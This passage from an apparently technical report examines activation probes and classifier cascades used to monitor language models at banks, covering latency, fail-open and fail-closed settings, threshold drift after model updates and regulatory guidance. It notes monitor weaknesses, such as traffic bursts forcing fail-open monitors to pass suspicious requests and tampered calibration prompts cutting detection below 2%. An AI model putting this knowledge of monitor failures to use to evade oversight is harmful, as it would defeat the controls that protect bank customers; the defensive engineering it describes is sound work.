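### Why a probe is cheap

In Llama 3.3 70B, the residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token. A linear probe on one layer performs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 16,000 operations per token. The model itself performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, two per parameter, whether or not the probe is running. The probe therefore increases the total computation by about one part in 8.5 million.

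Reading more layers adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A sparse autoencoder takes more computation. Computing the 32,768 features in Rakuten's filter takes about 270 million operations per token, which is under 2% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model does per token. Rakuten's sidecar adds more than the filter does, because it runs Llama 3.1 8B only to produce activations for the monitor. Even if the software stops the model at layer 12, where the probe reads, each token takes roughly 5 billion operations.

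Attention probes look expensive in long conversations, because they weigh every token against all the others. Kramár and colleagues show that the software can avoid repeating this work by keeping two running numbers per head, the weighted average so far, $A_n$, and the total weight so far, $Z_n$:

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{s_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

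$s_{n+1}$ sets the new token's weight and $v_{n+1}$ is its score. The software can discard the activation after each update, so memory use does not grow as the conversation gets longer.

But operation counts understate the delay. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) timed probes and text classifiers on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. The main model was Llama 3.2 3B.

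| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a probe that pools all tokens and layers | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a probe that learns which tokens and layers to weight | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With a 35-million-parameter attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| After a text classifier with 780 million parameters | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

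The pooling probe does almost no arithmetic, but it added 12% to the time. The slower probes were also more accurate, with F1 scores rising from 74% to 80% to 85% on a set of real chat prompts.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes. Meyoyan and Del Corro ran each text classifier before the main model, but a company could avoid much of the added delay by running both at the same time on separate chips. They also processed one prompt at a time, whereas a busy server processes several together.

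### Inside a serving engine

Serving programs such as vLLM save time by processing many customers' requests together. Each pass through the model, called a step, processes one table of activations with a row for each token. At the bank, a step might contain part of Ana's long prompt and the next token in each of two other customers' replies.

| Rows | Customer | Position in that customer's text |
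|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Ana | 512 to 515 |
| 4 | Ben | 87 |
| 5 | Chloe | 1,204 |

If Ben's reply then ends, row 4 belongs to Chloe in the next step. A monitor that still treated row 4 as Ben's could log an alarm against the wrong customer or stop the wrong reply. The Undercurrent library, which Khatri describes, rebuilds the table at every step. It gets the order of the requests from vLLM, along with the number of tokens each request has in the step and the number already processed, then counts through the rows. It raises an error if it finds a request it does not recognise.

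The library also has to capture the right activations. For speed, vLLM's version of Llama delays adding each layer's result to the residual stream, so an obvious way of reading the layer returns only the latest contribution instead of the running sum. A probe trained on the running sum would still produce a score, but it would be meaningless. Khatri's tests check that the captured activations agree to within 0.1% with those from a simpler program.

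Undercurrent runs its probes on the server's CPU, so it must first copy the activations off the GPU. One activation of 8,192 numbers takes up only 32 kilobytes, but the GPU may have to wait for the copy. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail built into the main model, identifies such waits as one source of delay, along with launching many small operations and updating scores one after another. To reduce these delays, the guardrail keeps the running scores on the GPU, computes them only at selected tokens and sends them out without pausing the model.

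Undercurrent can also slow a model because it requires a company to turn off CUDA graphs, a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it, so that the processor need not launch each one separately. The replay skips the Python code that Undercurrent uses to read activations. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured the speedup from CUDA graphs for a 7-billion-parameter model serving one request. They made each step 1.26 times as fast on an H100, a fast data-centre chip, and 3% faster on the slower L4. A company with H100s could therefore lose about a fifth of its speed before running any probes, although the loss is probably smaller when many requests share each step.

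Engineers can put the monitoring inside the graph, but this takes care. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) did so with instruments that measure a model's memory use, which are not classifiers but face the same obstacles. The first version cut the server's output by 52.8%. Instrumenting only one layer of 28 and merging the operations reduced the loss to 0.94%. At one point the instruments appeared not to slow the server, but only because the graph did not include them and they had recorded nothing. A bank can catch this fault by regularly sending a test message with an invented account number and checking that the alarm goes off.

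Stopping a reply also takes time. vLLM finishes each step before checking for cancelled requests, so at least one more token appears after an alarm, and a few more under heavy load. In a chat, the customer might see an extra word. For a payment, an extra token doesn't matter if the alarm comes early, because the bank's software acts only on a complete tool call. But if the alarm comes on the last token of the call, cancelling the request is too late, and only software that holds back the finished call can stop the payment.

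### The delay from an inline probe

An inline probe makes the model wait for its score before writing the next token. Khatri estimates the delay per step as

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

where $m_e$ is the number of activations that probe $e$ reads in the step, $t_c$ is the time to copy one activation, and $t_{p,e}$ is the time the probe takes to score it.

On a laptop, Khatri timed a very simple check at about 24 microseconds per activation and a small neural network at about 160. Suppose a bank uses the simple check on one layer and the network on four, and that copying takes an invented 20 microseconds. Each token then costs

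$$1 \times (20 + 24) + 4 \times (20 + 160) = 764 \text{ microseconds}$$

or about 0.23 seconds over a 300-token reply, which few customers would notice.

Monitoring adds more delay on a shared server. If 32 customers' replies share each step and the software scores their activations one at a time, the step takes 24 milliseconds longer. For a model that needs 20 milliseconds per step, this more than doubles everyone's wait. To fix this, the software can leave the activations on the GPU and multiply all 32 rows by the probe's weights in one operation. Khatri lists probes that run on the GPU as future work.

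Undercurrent's published measurements do not show how it would perform in production. Khatri ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a step. Overall speed stayed within 7% of the speed without probes in every configuration, and some runs with probes were faster, so the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on GPUs, where steps are much shorter and the same delay would be a larger share of each.

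### Checking alongside the model

An asynchronous probe works from a queue while the model generates the reply. It adds no delay, but the reply may be finished before the score arrives.

If the probe is slower than the model, the queue of activations fills up. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed to write a token. When the library discarded activations that did not fit in the queue, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe scored only about half of the activations and would miss an account number in the rest. When the library made the model wait instead, the probe scored every activation, but the server's output fell by 53%.

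The software can also hold text back briefly while the model keeps writing. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for a text filter that checks one sentence at a time, and the same arithmetic applies to a probe. Suppose a reply has $N$ tokens in $M$ sentences, the model writes $v$ tokens a second, and each check takes $D$ seconds. The filter takes 36 milliseconds per check, and the average reply has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences. The last column is calculated for a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

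| Method | Total time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished reply once | $N/v + D$ | 3.24 s |
| Stop the model after every sentence and check it | $N/v + MD$ | 3.78 s |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | $N/v + (M-1)\Delta + D$ | 3.24 s |

Here $\Delta = \max(0,\, D - N/(Mv))$ is the extra wait when checking a sentence takes longer than writing one. At 50 tokens a second, a sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write, so $\Delta$ is zero and the customer can start reading after about a quarter of a second. At 500 tokens a second, the model would write sentences faster than the filter could check them, and the added delay would rise from 36 to 276 milliseconds.

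Small text filters can keep pace with most models. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that a filter with one billion parameters took 3.7 milliseconds per decision, which was 37.5% of the time Llama 3 8B needed to write one token and 3.7% of the time the 70B version needed. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to choose a probe over a small text filter.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash or run out of time, so the bank has to decide in advance whether the monitor should fail open, letting the request continue unchecked, or fail closed, stopping the request. Undercurrent lets a company set a time limit for each inline probe and choose either response. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output is worse than a reply cut short.

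Suppose the monitor is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. In the earlier example of a million conversations a month, with one breach per 1,000, failing open would let through about 1,000 unchecked conversations, including about one breach. Failing closed would leave customers without an assistant for those 43 minutes. Failing open is better for ordinary chat, but failing closed is better for payments, because one unchecked breach could be expensive and impossible to reverse, and most payments can wait an hour.

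| | Chat answer | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Check alongside the model, holding each sentence until it has a score | Check alongside the model, but hold the finished tool call until the final score arrives |
| Monitor unavailable | Send the answer and log it for a later check | Hold the payment and ask an employee to approve it |

Some chat messages belong in the right-hand column. If the monitor is meant to keep personal data from reaching an outside vendor, as at Rakuten, failing open could send out data that nobody can retrieve.

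A fail-closed setting may also stop applying during a long fault. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent switches an inline probe to its default mode, in which the software waits for as long as the probe takes. Khatri describes the time limit and the choice of response only for the mode used before the switch. A bank should therefore test what happens to a payment after the switch.

### Google's cascade

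A cascade uses the probe to decide which cases deserve a more expensive check. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge whether a request was harmful. The rule has two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if the probe's score} \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < \text{score} < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if the score} \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

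With thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80, the cascade clears messages H, I and J from the ten invented messages scored earlier, flags A and B, and passes the other five to the language model. If the model judges those five correctly, the cascade makes no mistakes and uses half the computing needed for the model to read all ten. Most messages in real traffic are clearly harmless, so the share passed to the model can be far smaller.

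Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by, in effect, first sending every labelled case to the language model. They then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing those that add the fewest errors per language-model call saved.

Kramár and colleagues measure error as a weighted average of nine error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. The best cascade scored lower than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the firmer result is that the cascade roughly matched Flash for far less money. The researchers also chose the best cascade by comparing thresholds on the test data, which favours it a little.

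The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in two places and about 3% in another. Neither share alone explains a fiftyfold saving, since sending Flash 8% of requests, if they were of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them. The most likely explanation is that the requests sent to Flash were shorter than average, as some of the test prompts ran to nearly a million tokens.

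The ranking of the two methods depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the probe did better, with a score of 0.88% against 1.32% for Flash. A bank has to choose weights that reflect its own costs before it can say which method is better.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, gives its probe less authority than Google's. The probe scores every exchange as Claude writes, and it can let an exchange continue or escalate it, but never refuse it alone. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the escalated exchange, and the software combines the two scores:

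$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's output still counts at the second stage because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, combining them worked better than using either one alone.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, which cleared about 99% of them. The full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

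The paper compares this system with three predecessors. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the request that led to it.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier for all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
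| Probe, then a larger exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold saving compares the final system's compute, 3.5, with 150 for the most compute-intensive of the four systems. Part of that saving came from a newer, more efficient classifier, which had already cut compute to a third. The probe's own contribution is closer to the eightfold drop from 27.8 to 3.5, and the paper's other figures account for that drop almost exactly. In the third system, at 27.8, the small classifier used 77% of the compute, which leaves 6.4 for the larger one. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, reduces that 6.4 to 3.5.

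The figures show that adding the probe let the system use much less computation while keeping refusals rare, but not that it reduced refusals. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from a 2025 report on the first generation of classifiers. In the table above, the comparable older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the two later systems without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences may reflect the traffic.

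The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries refused, which would include any that were truly harmful, so it is not strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic's announcement, however, describes it as refusals of harmless queries.

### A cheap first filter

A mediocre monitor can still be useful as a first stage. One example is McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe, which flags conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. It caught far more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable when an alarm only triggers a second check.

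McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with the least certain probe scores to a language model, then averaged the probe's and the language model's scores. With a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for the task, sending 40% of cases worked as well as running the language model on all of them. This cascade typically cut computing by a factor of two to three. It performed nearly as well as the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, with much less computing.

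They chose uncertain cases by taking those closest to the median score, which would work poorly for a bank. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in 1,000 breaks policy, the median conversation is harmless, and the language model would review cases that need no second look. Fixed thresholds, which Google and Anthropic use, avoid this problem.

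A second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. The high-stakes probe wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors because of the word "emergency", and a language model would easily clear that question. The probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". If a low score ends the check, such a prompt never reaches the language model. If a probe escalates 95% of breaches and a classifier confirms 90% of those, the two stages together detect 85.5% of breaches.

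### What carries over to a bank

Google and Anthropic built their cascades for enormous traffic, and most companies have much less. To illustrate, suppose a bank has a million conversations a month, averaging 2,000 tokens each, and a small language model costs $1 per million tokens. Checking every conversation would cost $2,000 a month, and checking 5.5% of them would cost $110. The $1,890 saved would hardly pay for the engineers who maintain the probe. At 10,000 conversations a month, checking all of them would cost $20. The case for a probe is stronger with agents, because a text monitor that checks every step may have to reread the whole record so far each time.

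A bank may save more on staff than on computing. In the earlier example, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate produced 10,890 alarms a month, which took 1,815 hours to review. Suppose a language model screens those alarms first, clearing 95% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the real ones. Reviewers would then see about 1,310 alarms, which would take 218 hours, and the language model would cost about $22. Detection would fall from 90% of breaches to 81%. The 95% is optimistic because the false alarms are the harmless conversations that look most suspicious, but the saving would be large even if the model cleared far fewer.

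Probes can be trained with relatively few labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175. McKenzie and colleagues started with synthetic conversations and found that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it markedly. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, although the researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples. Synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available.

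The second stage can also produce labels for training the probe. Anthropic trained its probe on scores from a larger classifier, and this worked about as well as training on the original labels. A bank could likewise train its probe on its language model's classifications of escalated conversations. It should add a random sample of conversations that the probe let through, because otherwise the training data would leave out the cases the probe missed.

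A bank can most easily put its written policies in the prompt of the second-stage language model, so that the probe only has to recognise conversations where a rule might matter. But the share escalated may be much higher than Anthropic's 5.5%, because a bank's customers ask about investments far more often than Claude's users ask about chemical weapons. If 30% of conversations touch on investments and the probe cannot tell general facts from advice, the language model must read all of them, which removes most of the saving in computation.

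### The slowest responses

Escalation delays only the few requests that reach the second stage, so it barely changes the typical response time. In *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's test of its own two-stage text guardrail, about 10% of requests needed the second stage. The median check took 53 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 612 milliseconds. These figures exclude server startup and sudden bursts of traffic, both of which would make the slowest checks slower.

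Heavier traffic makes the slowest calls slower, even without a second stage. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a text classifier built for production, with a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. As traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median latency stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds.

An agent is more likely than a chatbot to run into these delays because the monitor checks it many times during a task. If each step has a 5.5% chance of escalation and the steps are independent, 43% of ten-step tasks include at least one escalation. An extra half-second is harmless in a task that takes a minute, but if the second stage is a human review, each escalated task would have to wait for an employee.

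Escalations also tend to arrive together. If a company sends thousands of customers a letter that resembles an attack, and they all upload it on the same morning, the second stage may receive many times its usual load. Checks would time out, and a monitor set to fail open would let the most suspicious requests through without the second check. A bank therefore needs to size the second stage for its busiest hour rather than its average one, and to treat timeouts as a separate kind of alarm.

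## Validating a monitor and keeping it valid when the model is updated

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one version of a language model. Updating the model changes its activations, but the probe still scores them with the same weights and threshold. The monitor may then flag many more harmless conversations than intended, or miss many more harmful ones, without producing an error message.

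### How an update moves the operating point

Suppose the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bank sets its threshold at 2.33, so 1% of harmless conversations raise alarms. The scores of harmful conversations follow a curve of the same shape, centred on 3. An update then moves every score by the same amount.

| | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
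|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. At a million conversations a month, the upward shift would produce about 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The bank would need more than 100 reviewers instead of twelve, and would notice the problem within a day. The downward shift is easier to miss because staff would see only a shorter queue.

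Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 test cells.

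The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, fell by more than half in one, and changed by a smaller factor in seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any cell.

Most of the increases came from replacing a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. A bank is unlikely to make that change to a running assistant. It is more likely to move from one chat model to the next, and Shire and Kim tested four such updates.

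| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 | 77% | 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74% | 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73% | 74% | −0.001 |

The Mistral monitor lost half of its detection rate, much like the downward shift in the invented example. It was the only one of the 18 cells to fail in this direction, so it does not show how common such losses are. The Llama and Qwen updates also changed the default text that the software adds to each prompt, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights. The distinction hardly matters to a bank, since both changes arrive in the same release.

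Even the Phi result is less reassuring than it looks, because after that update the probe was 2.2 times as likely to flag harmless questions that sound dangerous. The overall false-positive rate can hold steady while the rate on these hard negatives doubles, so a bank needs to measure both.

A bank's own fine-tuning can cause the same problem. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a safety dataset and, separately, on general instructions. The false-positive rate moved more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, after the safety training. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. The disturbance was greatest after 25 training steps, the fewest they tried, so a short update is not necessarily safe. Each result comes from a single training run.

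The models in this study had at most nine billion parameters, and none of the probes looked for a financial problem.

### Re-measuring and re-setting the threshold

The simplest check is to keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold, run them through the updated model and count the alarms. This requires no new labels. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% false alarm rate, the bank would expect only about ten alarms, so the count is noisy.

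Shire and Kim tested an alternative that uses all 1,000 scores. It takes their mean and standard deviation before the update ($\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$) and after it ($\mu_1$, $\sigma_1$), assumes a bell curve, and estimates how much the share above the threshold $T$ has changed:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In the invented example, the upward shift gives $G = 9.2$. The check raises an alarm when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

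The researchers compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A check should flag a combination if the monitor's false-positive rate at least doubled or halved after the update, and clear it otherwise.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of alarms | 94% | 89% |
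| Rule based on AUROC | 2% | 100% |

The estimate did no better overall than counting, so a bank can start with the count. The AUROC rule missed nearly everything.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the bank can use the same prompts' new scores to set a new threshold. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The detection rate did not always return to its earlier level. In the worst Mistral case, the update raised detection from 40% to 79% along with the false alarms, and the new threshold lowered it to 35%. The bank must protect the stored prompts from tampering, because when ten of the 1,000 were replaced with high-scoring harmful ones, the monitor with its new threshold caught under 2% of harmful prompts.

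A bank that kept no prompts might instead pick the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful traffic stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in the experiment, the extra attacks raised the threshold just as a shift in the scores would have, and the monitor then detected between a fifth and a third of harmful traffic.

### When the probe itself goes stale

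Resetting a threshold cannot help if the update has mixed up the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless text. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) looked for this damage by measuring AUROC before and after updates to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused big drops in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused big drops in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model with LoRA caused them in 54%.

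Personal-data probes degraded most, with big drops in 57% of cases across all the updates, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. This result may overstate the risk to a filter like Rakuten's, because the test conditions were unfavorable to the personal-data probes. One of the updates trained the model to remove personal data from text. The probes' median AUROC was only 0.85 before the updates, and they read only the last token of each prompt, whereas Rakuten's filter labels every token.

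In Shire and Kim's study, by contrast, AUROC barely moved, and none of the 18 cells was stale by Duan's criteria. The two studies used different models, data and updates, and Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. The results differ on how often an update damages the ranking, but both support testing again after fine-tuning, and neither is evidence that a good AUROC is enough. In Duan's data, the high-stakes probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.014, while their detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

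Duan found that the information usually survived in the activations after an update but had moved. Engineers can therefore repair a stale probe by realignment, in which they run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The probe itself doesn't change. Judged by AUROC, realignment repaired all 111 stale cases tested. However, Shire and Kim tried two versions of realignment and found that the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine of their first test conditions with one version, and in six of the nine with the other. A bank that realigns a probe therefore also has to reset its threshold.

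Duan also trained a predictor of which probes an update is most likely to damage, so engineers can check those first. This would help a company with thousands of combinations to test. But a bank with a dozen probes on one model can test them all in a single pass, since every probe can use the same stored activations.

Switching to an entirely different model is harder because the new model's activations may have a different length. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) studies how to transfer a probe to a new model using only unlabelled, neutral text. This could be useful to a bank that has deleted its training examples or cannot move them for privacy reasons. The simplest probes, built from the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, transferred best. The bank would still need harmless examples from its own traffic to set a threshold.

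Traffic can drift while the model stays the same, for instance when a bank launches a new product. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a test that continuously monitors for changes in how well a model's probabilities match outcomes, while limiting false alarms. It detected one gradually spreading change in 96% of trials, but took 1,919 observations on average. A bank that learns the true outcome of 100 conversations a day would need almost three weeks to collect that many. Such a test suits slow changes in traffic, but a model update needs a check before release.

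### What supervisors ask for

For 15 years, US banks validated their models according to a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text.

Under the new guidance, sound practice is to validate a model before first use, monitor it afterwards and consider recalibrating it when it does not perform as expected. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

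A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that it would soon ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI. That request was still only planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argued that regulators were right to remove an unsuitable framework but that failing to replace it was risky.

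The OCC filled part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring and documentation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But examiners may consider whether a bank reassesses a system after a material change, and whether its monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

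*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that federal examiners already ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in standard examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own list of questions and documents, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, published in February 2026, adapts the general AI framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both frameworks are voluntary.

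The UK's approach is broader. SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI, so both the language model and the probe are likely to count as models.

Two EU laws impose binding duties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks' computer systems and suppliers. It requires a bank to record, test and approve changes to its systems, which would include a new version of a model that the bank hosts. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are due to apply from December 2027. They cover AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, but not AI that detects financial fraud. An assistant that answers questions about accounts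 would usually fall outside these duties unless it also helps decide who gets a loan.

### Whether a probe counts as a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A probe fits this definition because it uses statistically fitted weights to turn activations into a probability. The guidance still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and a probe is neither, since it writes no text and takes no action. The OCC (2026) makes the same distinction in its November framework.

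A linear probe is a weighted sum, but it does not fall under the guidance's exclusion for simple arithmetic, which covers spreadsheet-like calculations with no statistical theory behind them. Many credit scorecards are also weighted sums, and banks have long validated them as models.

A bank could argue that a probe is only a component of the language model, and that the guidance therefore excludes it along with the model. This argument is harder to answer, because the probe cannot run without the language model, and Shire and Kim's results show that testing a probe apart from a particular version of the model reveals little. Neither US document addresses the point. Winning the argument would gain the bank little, however, because examiners applying the OCC's framework would still ask about much the same testing and monitoring.

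A prudent bank gives each probe its own entry in its model inventory, linked to the exact version of the language model the probe reads. The amount of validation can then depend on what the probe's alarm does. An alarm that only adds a note to a log needs less validation than one that blocks payments. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share. Probes that read the same language model share such a risk, even if they look like separate controls, because a single update to that model can disturb all of them at once.

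### When a vendor changes the model unannounced

A bank that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it decides when to update. A cloud provider that runs the model for the bank might change the weights' precision or the serving software without telling the bank. To check for changes, the bank can record a cryptographic hash of the weights if it has access to them. Otherwise, it can run its stored prompts every day.

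A bank cannot read the activations of a rented model, so the monitor most exposed to an unannounced change to the model is one that reads its replies through a sidecar. The sidecar stays the same, but the replies may become longer or change in style, which can shift the monitor's scores. A sidecar that checks only customers' messages is unaffected.

The bank can detect such a shift by sending the vendor's model the same 500 harmless prompts each day and scoring the replies. At a 1% false-positive rate, about five would normally raise alarms. If alarms are independent, fifteen or more would occur by chance less than once in ten years. A drop in alarms is harder to detect, because a day with none would occur by chance about once in five months. Comparing average scores is more sensitive and can reveal a shift in either direction. With 500 prompts, a change of a fifth of a standard deviation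 is more than three times the random error.

If the test detects a change, the bank can rely less on the monitor until it has reset the threshold, for example by sending payments to an employee for approval. It can also switch to an older version of the model if the vendor still offers one.

Contracts can help, but US supervisors are becoming less specific about what to put in them. In September 2026, four agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers that would drop the detailed lists of points to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for information a supplier is unable to share. Daily test results would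 be a good example.

DORA is stricter, requiring contracts for critical functions to make the supplier report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. A supplier could argue that a new model version does not qualify if it answers just as quickly. A bank should therefore ask for a clause that names model changes and sets a notice period long enough for the bank to repeat its tests.

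### What labels and scores are worth as records

The readable features of a sparse autoencoder help most during validation. Under SR 26-2, interpretability measures are one way to judge whether a model's design is sound, and a list of features can reveal shortcuts such as the question-mark flaw. The list is much less useful as a record of why a particular alarm went off, because it explains only the probe's score. Updating the model can make the list even less useful, because the autoencoder learned its features from the old model's activations.

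A stored score is more useful if the record also identifies the model version, the probe version and the threshold. A score of 2.5 might have been in the top 1% of scores in October but only in the top 10% after a model update in November. A bank should also keep the scores of conversations that raised no alarm. Without them, an investigator looking into a missed breach cannot tell whether its score was just below the threshold or far below it.

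The best record lets someone repeat the calculation. Storing the activations would be expensive. At 8 kilobytes per token for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a million conversations of 2,000 tokens would take up about 16 terabytes a month. The text of the same conversations takes up about 8 gigabytes, and the model's weights another 16, so a bank can store the text and weights and recompute the activations when it needs them.

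The recomputed numbers may differ slightly. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of chip, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%. A replay should therefore reproduce nearly every decision, but a conversation that scored very close to the threshold could get a different one, which is another reason to save the original score.

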